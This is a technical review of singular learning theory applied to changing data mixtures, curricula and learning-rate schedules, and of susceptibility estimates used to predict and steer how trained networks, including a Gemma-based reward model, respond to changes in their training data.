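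The proposition does not explain these correlations, because M is infinite in the experiments, where none of the 20 new classes appeared in pretraining. Munn and Wei note that pretraining on horses and fine-tuning on cars would make M infinite, and they chose a large and diverse set of pretraining classes to reduce the problem, but adding more old classes does not give the new ones a positive probability. The fine-tuning also differs from the theory, which keeps the network's last layer fixed and varies the others. In the experiments, most of the learning happened in a new, randomly initialized last layer, and the other layers had a much lower learning rate.

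The settings that Munn and Wei varied may also affect transfer in ways unrelated to free energy. Munn and Wei chose high learning rates, small batches and high momentum because earlier work had found that these lower free energy. The 85 checkpoints come from 17 settings, so they are not 85 independent tests.

The correlations also don't separate the effect of λ from that of the loss. With 38,400 pretraining images, a difference of 0.01 in the average loss changes the free energy by 384 nats, as much as a difference of 36 in λ. Munn and Wei observe that the training losses often ended close together, but a difference of 0.01 would be hard to see on a plot of the whole run. Correlating accuracy separately with the loss and with the estimated LLC would show how much of the result is due to λ.

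## Curricula and data mixtures that change during training

Developers of language models usually change the mixture of data during training, following a schedule called a curriculum. Typically, they begin with web pages and later raise the share of mathematics, code and worked solutions. The learner has samples from every stage of the curriculum, and its free energy depends on all of them. If the distribution changes only after training, the learner has no samples from the new distribution.

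### The order of the documents

Suppose the documents come from several sources, and source j supplies n_j of them. Let L_j(w) be the expected loss on one document from source j, and L̂_j(w) the average loss on the n_j documents. If the model treats documents as independent given w, the likelihood has one factor per document, and

F_n = −log ∫ φ(w) exp(−Σ_j n_j L̂_j(w)) dw, where n is the sum of the n_j.

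Rearranging the documents only reorders the terms of a sum, so it changes neither the free energy nor the final posterior. Apart from sampling noise, both depend only on the counts n_j. A curriculum can change the posteriors along the way but not the one at the end. (The order of words within a document still matters, because each document is a single sample.)

F_n is also the learner's total log loss over the run, so reordering a given set of documents cannot lower that total. Putting easy documents first lowers the losses early in the run and raises the later ones by the same total amount.

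The same holds if an engineer picks the next source based on how training is going. The counts are then random, but the posterior still depends only on which documents the learner has seen. But picking individual documents by their content changes L_j, because the chosen documents no longer follow the distribution of their source.

### Sources that share a best parameter

The theorem of Elliott and colleagues does not apply to a changing mixture, but a short argument still gives the free energy formula if one parameter w₀ is best for every source. The excess losses K_j(w) = L_j(w) − L_j(w₀) are then never negative. If each source satisfies the relatively finite variance condition, Watanabe's theory for independent samples bounds the noise from source j by M_j √(n_j K_j(w)), where M_j is bounded in probability. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total noise is at most M √(Σ_j n_j K_j(w)),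 where M is also bounded in probability. The rest of the proof is the same as for a Markov chain. If every source keeps a fixed positive share of the samples, the formula holds with the λ and m of the sum of the K_j, and the shares affect only the bounded term.

The model with separate means a and b for red and blue inputs is an example. If both true means are zero, the excess loss is a² on red inputs and b² on blue ones. Either colour alone gives λ = ½, and any fixed positive shares of the two give λ = 1. For n_1 red and n_2 blue samples, the penalty without its bounded term is

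½ log n_1 + ½ log n_2.

The penalty is 13.8 with a million samples of each colour, and 6.9 + 3.5 = 10.4 with a million red samples and a thousand blue ones. In the second case, it rises by 6.9 over the red samples and by 3.5 over the blue ones, whichever colour comes first.

A single run does not determine the λ for the penalty of 10.4, because λ describes how the penalty grows, which depends on how the run would continue. The table gives three possibilities.

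| As the red count n_1 grows, the blue count | Penalty | At n_1 = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| stays at 0.1% of n_1 | log n_1 − 3.5 | 10.4 |
| equals √n_1 | ¾ log n_1 | 10.4 |
| stays at 1,000 | ½ log n_1 + 3.5 | 10.4 |

The data are the same in every row, but the coefficient is 1, ¾ or ½. When a source's share shrinks towards zero, no single λ computed from the model and the sources can describe the penalty, so one has to keep the counts separate.

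### Sources that conflict

The posterior behaves differently if no parameter is best for every source. Suppose that region 1 of parameter space fits source A and region 2 fits source B. Each region has an extra loss of 0.01 nats per sample on the source it does not fit, and λ is 5 lower in region 1 than in region 2. For simplicity, assume that both values of λ are the same for every mixture.

After 10,000 samples of A, the free energy of region 1 is lower by 100 nats from the losses and 46 from the λ term. The data then switch to B. Each new sample reduces the lead by 0.01, and after 10,000 of them the two regions have the same total loss. Region 1 still leads because it is simpler. The posterior changes its preference only when

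0.01 (n_B − n_A) = 5 log(n_A + n_B),

which happens after about 15,100 samples of B. This calculation leaves out the noise. If the two regions make similar predictions, the difference between their total losses has a standard deviation of about 22 nats by then, which can move the switch by some 2,200 samples in either direction.

If the run contains 10,000 samples of A and 20,000 of B in total, their order determines when the posterior begins to favour region 2.

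| Order | Region 2 favoured from about |
|---|---|
| All of A, then all of B | sample 25,100 |
| Shuffled | sample 14,400 |
| All of B, then all of A | sample 4,200 |

In every case, region 2 ends up ahead by 48 nats. The order matters only if training stops early. After 20,000 samples, a learner that saw A first favours region 1, while the other two favour region 2.

A large model may be able to distinguish the sources and fit both. Suppose a third region has no extra loss on either source but has a λ 20 higher than region 1's. With 10,000 samples of A and 20,000 of B, its complexity term is 206 nats higher than region 1's and its loss term is 200 nats lower, so the posterior still favours region 1. With ten times as many samples of each, the differences are 252 and 2,000 nats, and the posterior favours the third region. Conflict between sources therefore matters most when the model is too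 small to separate them or one source has few samples.

### When the average loss has no limit

When the data come from several sources, the average loss L_n(w) is close to Σ_j (n_j/n) L_j(w). The free energy formula requires L_n(w) to have a limit, which it has only if the shares n_j/n converge. In the run that starts with A, the share of A falls from 1 to ⅓ during the second stage, so L_n changes throughout that stage.

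The shares of A and B may never converge. If A and B alternate in blocks, each twice as long as the one before, the share of A keeps swinging between about ⅓ and ⅔. In the example with two regions, the region where the posterior concentrates eventually switches in every block, and there is no limiting L from which to compute λ.

If the shares settle fast enough, the final mixture determines λ. The order of the documents doesn't matter, so they behave like i.i.d. samples from the mixture, except that the number from each source is fixed, which removes some of the noise. Under the relatively finite variance condition, an error of order 1/√n in the shares is small enough, because it changes the exponent by no more than ordinary sampling noise does and so affects only the bounded term. With a fixed warm-up of 10,000 samples from A, followed by a constant mixture, the shares easily settle fast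 enough, since the warm-up's effect on them falls as 1/n.

Even then, an exact balance between conflicting sources is a problem. If A and B have equal shares in the two-region example, the regions have the same expected loss, and region 1 should have an advantage of 5 log n. After a million samples this advantage is 69 nats, but the random difference between the losses has a standard deviation of about 140. The condition therefore fails, as it did with the two biased coins, and chance may determine which region the posterior favours.

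### How gradient descent weights recent data

The result of gradient descent depends on the order of the data. Suppose a learner estimates the mean of a stream of numbers by moving its estimate a fraction η of the way towards each new number. This is gradient descent on the squared error with learning rate η. The number seen k steps ago has weight η(1 − η)^k, so older numbers count for less. If η is 0.001 and the stream contains 10,000 numbers with mean 0 followed by 1,000 with mean 1, the final estimate is about 0.63. The average of all the numbers, which is also the posterior mean under a flat prior, is 0.09.

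If the learning rate at step t is 1/t instead, the estimate equals the average of the numbers so far, so their order has no effect. The learning rate schedule therefore affects how strongly gradient descent favours recent data.

*Straight to Zero* (2025) reports the same effect in language models, based on the loss of trained models on their own training batches in the original order. Models trained with a constant learning rate, or one that fell only to a tenth of its peak, strongly overfitted the last batches. Models whose learning rate fell linearly to zero did not, and their loss was lowest on batches from slightly before the end.

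*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) uses this kind of curve to decide where to put the best data. In one experiment, each model received the same high-quality data in a different tenth of the run. Final validation loss was best when the data came at the curve's lowest point. When the learning rate falls in steps, this point can be well before the end of the run. For AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, the shape of the curve depends on a single timescale, set jointly by the learning rate, weight decay and batch size.

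### The stages of Olmo 3

Few developers publish their full data schedule. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one for language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The pretraining mix has 5.93 trillion tokens, and a second stage, called midtraining, adds 100 billion. The last stage adds 50 billion for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger one, and lengthens the context from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. About a third of the tokens in this stage come from long documents, and the rest repeat the midtraining mix.

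| Type of data | Pretraining | Midtraining |
|---|---|---|
| General and science web pages | 76.1% | 27.5% |
| Scientific PDFs and papers | 14.5% | 5.0% |
| Code | 6.9% | 20.0% |
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 19.2% |
| Questions, answers and instructions | none | 20.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | none | 8.3% |

The last two stages contain 2.5% of the smaller model's tokens, but later stages are larger in other recipes. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), SmolLM3's developers report 8 trillion tokens in the first stage and 3.2 trillion (29% of the total) in the later ones. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes 600.51 billion midtraining tokens in three stages, with contexts of up to 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000 tokens. The share of data from tool-using agents rises from 1.5% to 3.3% over these stages.

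The counts can also include repeated documents. Olmo 3's pretraining mix takes 152 billion tokens from a pool of 34 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, so each page appears more than four times on average. Repetition raises a source's weight in the posterior without adding information.

A Bayesian learner would give every token equal weight. If the pretraining data favoured one region of parameter space and the midtraining data another, the second region could have the higher posterior probability only if its advantage per midtraining token were about 60 times the first region's advantage per pretraining token. Midtraining could still have a large effect on parameters that pretraining left free, as the first thousand blue samples do in the example with two colours.

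Ettinger and colleagues tested possible midtraining sources by continuing training briefly while lowering the learning rate. One test used 10 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the pretraining total, and half of them were synthetic mathematics. The score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose by 38.2 points. Some of the gain may come from the lower learning rate, because the comparison is with the model before the test.

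They also compared two 100-billion-token mixes with opposite emphases. One omitted mathematics, code and reasoning, and the other omitted question answering and instructions.

| Midtraining mix | Mathematics | Code | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without mathematics, code and reasoning | 27.5 | 11.9 | 72.5 |
| Without question answering and instructions | 60.8 | 35.6 | 65.9 |
| Final mix | 57.3 | 31.2 | 73.1 |

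These differences do not show that the models forgot earlier data. A model may score lower on question answering because training on new data made it forget what it had learned, or because it never received the extra training. Only forgetting would conflict with the Bayesian account, and telling these explanations apart would require scores from before midtraining.

Some of the developers' precautions suggest that they expect forgetting. They kept web pages and PDFs in the midtraining mix to avoid moving too far from the pretraining distribution. A Bayesian learner would not need this precaution, because it would still give the earlier documents their full weight. The developers also focused on removing test questions from the later stages, citing evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

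### The same data in a different order

The most direct way to test the effect of order is to keep the amount of each kind of data fixed and change only the schedule. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs that do this. The main model has 630 million parameters. It first trains on 200 billion tokens of web text and then on another 21 billion, of which 10%, 25% or 48% are mathematical pages. The experiments vary when the model sees the mathematical pages. A Bayesian posterior would be the same at the end of every schedule, apart from differences between the sampled documents.

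The trained networks differed. When the learning rate fell throughout the second phase, spreading the mathematics out and mixing it with web text gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end. When the learning rate stayed constant, the ranking reversed, and saving the mathematics for the end gave the lowest loss on mathematics but a higher loss on web text. Both results held for all three shares of mathematics and for a larger, 3-billion-parameter model of a different design.

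The paper explains the reversal with a model of noisy gradient descent on a quadratic loss. Some directions in parameter space affect the loss only on the mathematical data. The initial error in such a direction shrinks exponentially with R, the sum over all steps of the learning rate times the share of mathematics in the data. With a constant learning rate, R depends only on the total amount of mathematics, so schedules with the same total leave the same fraction of the initial error. They differ in how much gradient noise remains, and a final stage of pure mathematics removes the most noise.

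When the learning rate falls during training, R also depends on when the mathematics appears. Suppose the learning rate falls linearly from 1 to 0 over a phase of length 1, and mathematics makes up 10% of the data. R is 0.005 if all the mathematics comes in the last tenth of the phase and 0.05 if it is spread evenly. The paper proves that saving all the mathematics for the end is not optimal in this model if the learning rate falls nearly to zero and mathematics makes up less than about 63% of the data.

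The best results came from starting to train on mathematics before lowering the learning rate. In all 19 sweeps, the best learning-rate decay took up only the last 10% to 40% of the period in which the model saw mathematics.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) finds a similar interaction. The developers raised the share of curated data in the last tenth of training. This gave the best average score of the four runs, 38.10, when the learning rate stayed constant until that point and then fell. When the learning rate instead fell gradually along a cosine curve, raising the share gave a slightly lower score than leaving it unchanged. This experiment is weaker evidence about order, because raising the share also changes how much curated data the model sees in total.

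Other studies order individual documents. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) sorts examples by their estimated influence on training. The best curricula beat random order by 12.42 percentage points for one type of model and 4.62 for another. The mix of sources hardly changed during the runs, so a changing mixture probably does not explain the gains. But these were the largest gains among several curricula, and the models were trained on little data.

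*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) tries to separate the effect of which data are chosen from the effect of their order. For three curricula that reached their best performance before training ended, it retrains on only the documents seen up to that point, in random order. These shuffled runs did better than random order on the full data but worse than the original curricula. This suggests that order helps, although choosing the stopping point by the curriculum's best score favours the curriculum.

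Theory also gives reasons to expect the order of examples to affect gradient descent, even when every example is informative. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (2023) studies a network that must learn the product of k unknown coordinates out of d, each equal to 1 or −1. If training starts with a suitable subset of the examples, a form of noisy gradient descent learns the product in a number of steps roughly proportional to d. The paper does not prove a lower bound on the number of samples that ordinary training needs, but its experiments show a clear difference between the two kinds of training. Order does not affect Bayesian inference. With d = 100 and k = 5, there are about 75 million candidate products, and each random example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so 30 examples usually identify the right one.

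The benefit of a curriculum depends on the learning rate. In the solvable model of *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025), presenting examples from easy to hard was optimal in every setting considered when the learning rate and the order were optimised together.

Some features of learning change little when the order or mixture of the data changes. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) trained Pythia models on the same sequences in random order and under three linguistic curricula. All the runs passed through the same broad phases, and the curricula mainly changed how long each phase lasted. Random order made training less stable in the smaller models, but the difference narrowed as model size increased. Sorting by linguistic difficulty also changed the mix of sources over time, so the effects of difficulty and source can't be separated in this study. *Smooth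 Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) compared two mixtures of one synthetic task over 400,000 steps. Examples that a model learned early under one mixture tended to be learned early under the other, with more variation among those learned late.

These results are consistent with the idea that the stages depend mainly on the model and the content of the data. They do not show that the free energy determines the stages, because none of the studies measured λ.

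### Estimating the LLC when the mixture changes

A literature search found no published measurement of how the local learning coefficient (LLC) changes when the data mixture changes during a training run. In the closest work, Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, point out that changing the data distribution changes the LLC at each minimum. They reweight training data to favour particular solutions, but only before training begins, and leave adjustments during a run to future work. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, study the loss geometry of Pythia-1B at all 154 released checkpoints, but the model was trained on one corpus throughout.

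When the mixture changes, such a measurement would require choosing which data distribution to use, because the LLC depends on both the parameter and the distribution. In the example with two colours, an LLC computed on the current training data would jump from ½ to 1 when blue inputs joined the mixture, even if the network had not changed. Evaluating every checkpoint on both the old and new mixtures would separate changes in the network from changes in the data.

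The usual settings may also fail to detect a small source. If blue inputs make up 0.1% of the mixture and nβ is 30, the estimate for this example is 0.51 rather than 1, because changes in b barely affect the sampler. Detecting the second ½ would take an nβ of several thousand. Chen and Murfet describe the same limit on resolution for weak patterns in text.

The LLC is also hard to estimate just after a switch, because it is defined at a local minimum and the network is usually not near a minimum of the new loss. Sampled parameters can then have a lower loss than the network itself, which makes the estimate negative. Ji and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how far the network's predictions move from the checkpoint's predictions when its parameters change. This divergence is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum whatever data it trained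 on. The resulting coefficient describes how tightly the current predictions constrain the parameters, and it can differ from the coefficient of the training loss if the model does not fit the data exactly.

Ji and colleagues also report that the usual sampler, with standard settings, moves each weight of Pythia-1B by several times the weight's own size and changes the model's predictions. They therefore restrict sampling to a region where the predictions stay nearly the same. Without a similar check, a jump in the LLC when the mixture changes could reflect how far the sampler moved on the new data.

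## Measured responses of trained models to small changes in the data mixture

One can predict how a small enough change in the data mixture will affect the posterior by using samples from the posterior for the old mixture, without training on the new one. Physicists use the same method to predict how a magnet will respond to a weak field from its random fluctuations when there is no field, and call the rate of response a susceptibility. Since 2025, researchers have estimated susceptibilities for language models and other networks, and in a few cases have retrained the networks on the changed data to check the predictions.

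### From a small change to a covariance

Let q' be a second data distribution, such as computer code, and let h be its share in a mixture with q:

q_h = (1 − h) q + h q'.

The expected loss on q_h is L^h(w) = L(w) + h ΔL(w), where ΔL(w) is the expected loss on q' minus the expected loss on q. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this loss to define a posterior proportional to φ(w) exp(−nβL^h(w)). An observable ψ can be any function of the parameters. Its susceptibility χ is the rate at which its posterior average changes with h, at h = 0, divided by nβ.

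Raising h by a small amount dh multiplies the posterior density at w by exp(−nβ ΔL(w) dh), and the density then has to be rescaled to integrate to one. Parameters with an above-average ΔL lose weight and the others gain it. In relative terms, the density at w changes at the rate −nβ(ΔL(w) − ⟨ΔL⟩), where ⟨ ⟩ is the average over the original posterior. Multiplying by ψ(w) and averaging gives

χ = −(⟨ψ ΔL⟩ − ⟨ψ⟩⟨ΔL⟩) = −Cov(ψ, ΔL).

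The right-hand side involves only the posterior for the original data.

Suppose the model gives each observation a normal distribution with mean w and variance ½, the prior is flat, and the observations have mean 0 under q and mean 1 under q'. Apart from terms that do not contain w, L(w) is w² and L^h(w) is (w − h)². The posterior is normal with mean h and variance 1/(2nβ). The posterior mean of w therefore rises at rate 1 as h increases, and the susceptibility of w is 1/(nβ). The covariance formula gives the same value, since ΔL is 1 − 2w and −Cov(w, ΔL) is therefore twice the variance of w, or 1/(nβ).

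If the observable is the excess loss on the old data, w², its average is h² + 1/(2nβ), and the susceptibility is zero. With nβ = 30, the average at h = 0.13 is about twice its value at h = 0. A linear approximation does not capture this increase because it is entirely second order in h.

This calculation depends on the data only through the population loss L^h, so it compares two fixed mixtures and does not model the order of the training data. A curriculum that puts all the code at the end has the same h as one that spreads it evenly, and so the same predicted response, although the trained networks can differ.

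In practice, researchers replace L with an average over samples. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a proof by Elliott and Murfet that the resulting estimate converges to χ as nβ grows and β goes to zero. The small β also reduces the harm from dependent data. With t = nβK, the noise in the exponent is of size √β √t, compared with √t in the ordinary posterior, where β is 1. In the reward-model experiment described below, β is 0.004, so the noise is about 0.06 √t. Even if dependence multiplied the variance by 19, as in the misspecified Markov chain, the noise would rise only to about 0.28 √t.

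### Susceptibility and the data-refined LLC

The data-refined LLC is the local learning coefficient of a fixed network w*, computed with the loss on a chosen data distribution instead of the training distribution. Baker and colleagues describe the susceptibility of the loss as a kind of rate of change of this coefficient. The two are related, but the LLC estimate for q_h changes for two reasons. The posterior moves, and the loss being averaged is now the loss on q_h. The rate of change of the estimate at h = 0 is

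(nβ)² χ + nβ ⟨ΔL(w) − ΔL(w*)⟩, with ψ(w) = L(w) − L(w*).

The susceptibility accounts only for the first term, because it keeps the observable fixed.

The second term can be just as large. Suppose L(w) = w², and the loss on q' is 3w² because its inputs are larger. Every mixture has λ = ½, and with a flat prior the LLC estimate is also ½ for every h. The new data still concentrate the posterior and lower the average of w², so the first term is −1, while the second is +1. A negative susceptibility therefore does not imply a lower LLC on the new mixture.

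### Attention heads in a small language model

Baker and colleagues studied the small transformer that Hoogland and colleagues had trained. It has two layers, each with eight attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. The new data came from collections that included GitHub code, legal opinions, patents, Wikipedia, scientific papers and company emails, most with 100,000 rows. Without retraining the model, Baker's team estimated the effect of giving each collection a 10% share of the data mixture.

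Each observable was the increase in loss when the sampler varied the weights of one head and kept the others fixed. Baker and colleagues also calculated the susceptibility to a single token in its context, for which ΔL is the loss on that token minus the average loss. The susceptibility to any collection of tokens is the average of their individual susceptibilities, so one set of posterior samples can be used for many mixtures. They compared these averages with direct estimates for the 10% mixtures and found a correlation of 0.958 and a slope of 9.8, compared with a theoretical slope of 10. This confirms that the two calculations agree, but it does not test how a retrained network would respond.

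A negative value for a token, relative to the head's average, means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to raise the loss on that token, so the head probably helps to predict it. A positive value suggests that the head favours other continuations. The value can depend on context. For one head, the token "to" had mostly positive values in ordinary English and negative values in the typesetting commands of scientific papers.

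They arranged the values for 20,000 tokens per collection in a table with a column for each head, and looked for the combinations of heads that explained most of the variance. The first component explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was nearly the same for all heads and separated word endings from word beginnings and spaces. The second component explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from the rest in all four training runs they examined.

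The uniform first component may come partly from the estimator. The estimate for each head contains a covariance over that head's weights, but also the head's average loss increase multiplied by the average change in the token's loss when all weights vary. That product has the same pattern over tokens for every head, up to a constant factor.

### Choosing data to produce a response

Wang and Murfet invert the calculation. They collect susceptibilities in a matrix χ with a row for each observable and a column for each possible change in the data. Up to a constant factor, a small change dh in the data shifts the observables by dμ = χ dh. To obtain a desired shift, they use

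dh = χ† dμ,

where χ† is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, which gives the smallest change that produces the shift. If one observable responds with strengths 3 and 4 to two sources, the smallest change that raises it by 1 is 0.12 of the first source and 0.16 of the second.

In the first test, the small language model was retrained with a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 on the tokens that the second component associates with induction, which are mostly repetitions of rare phrases. There were four runs for each weight. With weight 0, induction heads almost never formed, and the susceptibilities to induction patterns were about a tenth as large as with weight 1. With weights 2 and 4, the heads formed earlier. Models typically had one induction head with weight 1 and often had three with weight 4.

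The direction of these effects agrees with the prediction, but it would also follow from the simpler idea that a network learns patterns faster when they have more weight in training. The experiment did not compare the size of the effects with a predicted size. Calculating enough token susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

The result of the second test is harder to explain by frequency alone. Transformers had to classify sequences of up to 40 brackets as correctly nested or not. The training set contained no sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as ")(". A network could classify every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or by just counting brackets. The omitted sequences can be used to test which rule it learned, because only a network that checks the nesting rejects them.

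Wang and Murfet estimated susceptibilities for 1,024 training sequences in networks that had learned each rule, looking for sequences that affected the two solutions differently. One type, "almost nested", is a correct sequence followed by two extra closing brackets. The other, "almost equal", has two extra brackets of one kind and satisfies a further condition on their order. Both types are incorrect under both rules. Wang and Murfet added many such sequences to the training set, removed other incorrect ones, and trained 100 networks on each version of the training set.

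| Training set | Predicted effect on the LLC | Measured effect on the LLC | Mean accuracy on omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | rises for nesting | rises for nesting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" | rises for counting | falls, most for nesting | 0.497 |

The interventions changed accuracy in the intended directions. With more "almost nested" sequences, all 100 networks learned to count. The second intervention was predicted to favour nesting by raising the LLC of counting, but it did so by lowering the LLC of nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear approximation. The term that the susceptibility omits could also explain the difference, since they measured the LLC with the loss on the new data.

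### Retraining a reward model

Wang and colleagues applied the method to a much larger network, a reward model based on Google's Gemma 2 9B. A reward model scores a language model's answers and is trained on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has labelled one as better. Such models often favour long or heavily formatted answers. The benchmark RM-Bench measures this bias with three splits. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy split, the styles match in the Normal split, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the Hard split.

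The researchers estimated how each of 74,508 training pairs affected the loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard splits, aiming to raise the loss on Easy and lower it on the other two. They then retrained the model with the weights from the pseudo-inverse, using five random seeds. Accuracy on Hard rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on Easy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and accuracy on another benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 1.4 points.

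Accuracy on Normal fell by 1.5 points, although the target specified a lower loss there. The model also became much worse at recognising that a harmless request deserves an answer rather than a refusal, and its accuracy on the Easy examples of this kind fell by 44 points. Wang and colleagues traced most of that fall to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. The method had given these pairs an average weight of only 0.27. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the fall to 13 points and kept the gain on Hard.

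A second target specified a separate shift for each question type, in which Easy losses were to rise and Hard losses were to fall by equal amounts. The table compares the requested shifts, in relative units, with the measured changes in accuracy.

| Type of question | Requested shift | Easy accuracy | Hard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.5 | −2.0 | +12.1 |
| Code | 2.0 | −2.1 | +2.1 |
| Mathematics | 1.0 | −17.2 | +22.7 |
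| Requests to refuse | 1.0 | −0.9 | +0.8 |
| Requests to answer | 1.0 | −1.7 | +9.8 |

Code had the largest requested shift, but its accuracy changed by no more than the uncertainty between seeds. Mathematics had half that shift and the largest response. The responses need not be proportional to the shifts, because accuracy is not the same as loss and the model already refused harmful requests almost perfectly. But the linear formula still predicted their relative sizes poorly.

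Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they worked far outside the linear range. For the first target, the formula requires the average Hard loss to fall by about 2 nats, although random guessing gives a loss of only 0.69 nats per pair. The weights were negative for 5.3% of pairs with the first target and 18.1% with the second, and the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in these pairs. In their view, the theory gives a direction for the change, and its usefulness at this strength is an empirical finding. They also tuned the target and the strength on the benchmarks they report.

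The direction seems to reflect something in the data. Weights calculated for the 9-billion-parameter model raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and by 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one. In a Llama model, which has a different design, the gain was only 2.8 points (standard error 1.6). Weights based on length alone did far worse than the susceptibility weights.

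The pseudo-inverse can also magnify estimation errors. If the true strength of a response is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.005, the prescribed change in the data is twice as large as it should be. Wang and colleagues mention a regularised inverse that avoids this problem but did not test it.

### Physical systems with a natural parameter

There are other ways to change a distribution besides mixing two data sets. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on 16 × 16 grids in which each cell is occupied with probability h, with h ranging from 0.35 to 0.6. They kept only grids with a connected path of occupied cells from bottom to top. The network predicts the cells one at a time, and sometimes, given the cells already seen, the next cell must be occupied for a path to be possible.

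Hitchcock and colleagues estimated how the loss on these critical cells contributes to the response to h. The contribution was positive throughout the range. They concluded from this that grids with a smaller h make it easier to learn about paths. Networks retrained on more grids with a small h learned to produce long connected clusters sooner, and networks trained on more grids with a large h learned to do so later. Neither the loss nor the size of its gradient indicated this choice of data, although comparing gradient directions gave a similar ordering. The retraining confirmed the direction they predicted, but they did not predict how much faster learning would be.

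In a second experiment, a transformer predicted the motion of 64 colliding particles. This system has no natural h, so the experiment used a distribution proportional to q(x) exp(hs(x)), where s(x) is the total collision force in state x. The susceptibility of the attention heads' loss changed from positive to negative at about the time the network learned to predict collisions. The susceptibility for the whole network showed no such change. The experiment did not include retraining the network on more collisions.

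### Where the linear approximation fails

Near a singular point, linear response may be accurate only for very small h. Suppose the model treats each observation as normal with mean θ² and variance ½, the true mean is zero, and the prior on θ is flat. Then L is θ⁴, apart from a constant, and λ = ¼. Adding a share h of data with mean 1 changes the loss to (θ² − h)², and adding the same share with mean −1 changes it to (θ² + h)². In both cases λ rises to ½ for any positive h.

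At a fixed nβ, the posterior still changes smoothly. The average prediction ⟨θ²⟩ initially changes by 0.27 per unit of h, regardless of nβ. But the best prediction rises by 1 per unit of h when the new data have mean 1, and stays at zero when they have mean −1. The table gives ⟨θ²⟩ before and after the new data reach a 10% share.

| nβ | Mean of new data | Before | Linear prediction | Actual value |
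|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.062 | 0.089 | 0.099 |
| 30 | −1 | 0.062 | 0.035 | 0.041 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.003 | 0.031 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | −1 | 0.003 | −0.024 | 0.0003 |

The negative prediction is impossible because θ² cannot be negative. In this model, linear response is accurate only when h is small compared with 1/√(nβ), so for a given change in the data, it becomes less accurate as the posterior becomes more concentrated.

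The set of best parameters can also change without affecting the chosen observable. In the earlier model with separate means a and b for red and blue inputs, adding blue inputs to red ones restricts the best parameters to a single value of b. The loss on red inputs does not depend on b, so the susceptibility of that loss does not reveal the new constraint.

Linear response can fail completely when the posterior moves to a different region. Suppose that after 10,000 samples the log posterior probability of region 1 is 50 nats higher than that of region 2, and that each old sample replaced by one from a new source shifts the difference by 0.1 nats towards region 2. Region 2 becomes the more probable region once the new source's share, h, passes 5%. Its posterior probability is about 2 × 10^(−22) at h = 0, and the linear prediction for h = 10% is about 2 × 10^(−20), but the true probability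 at that share is almost 1. A sampler that stays near one network cannot detect region 2, which is why Wang and Murfet measured the two bracket solutions separately.

The sampler's settings affect the estimated response even when there is only one region. Baker and colleagues used nβ = 30 with the loss averaged over tokens, which gives the data as much weight as 30 tokens of text, and a localising Gaussian term of strength γ = 300. In the example with mean w, the average of w would move by only h/6 under these settings when the best parameter moves by h. Under the settings for the grid experiment, nβ = 50 and γ = 0.5, it would move by 0.995h. Baker and colleagues consider the effect of such settings poorly understood, and Hitchcock and colleagues did not study it systematically. An estimated response therefore depends on the sampler as well as the network, and its size is harder to interpret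 than its sign.
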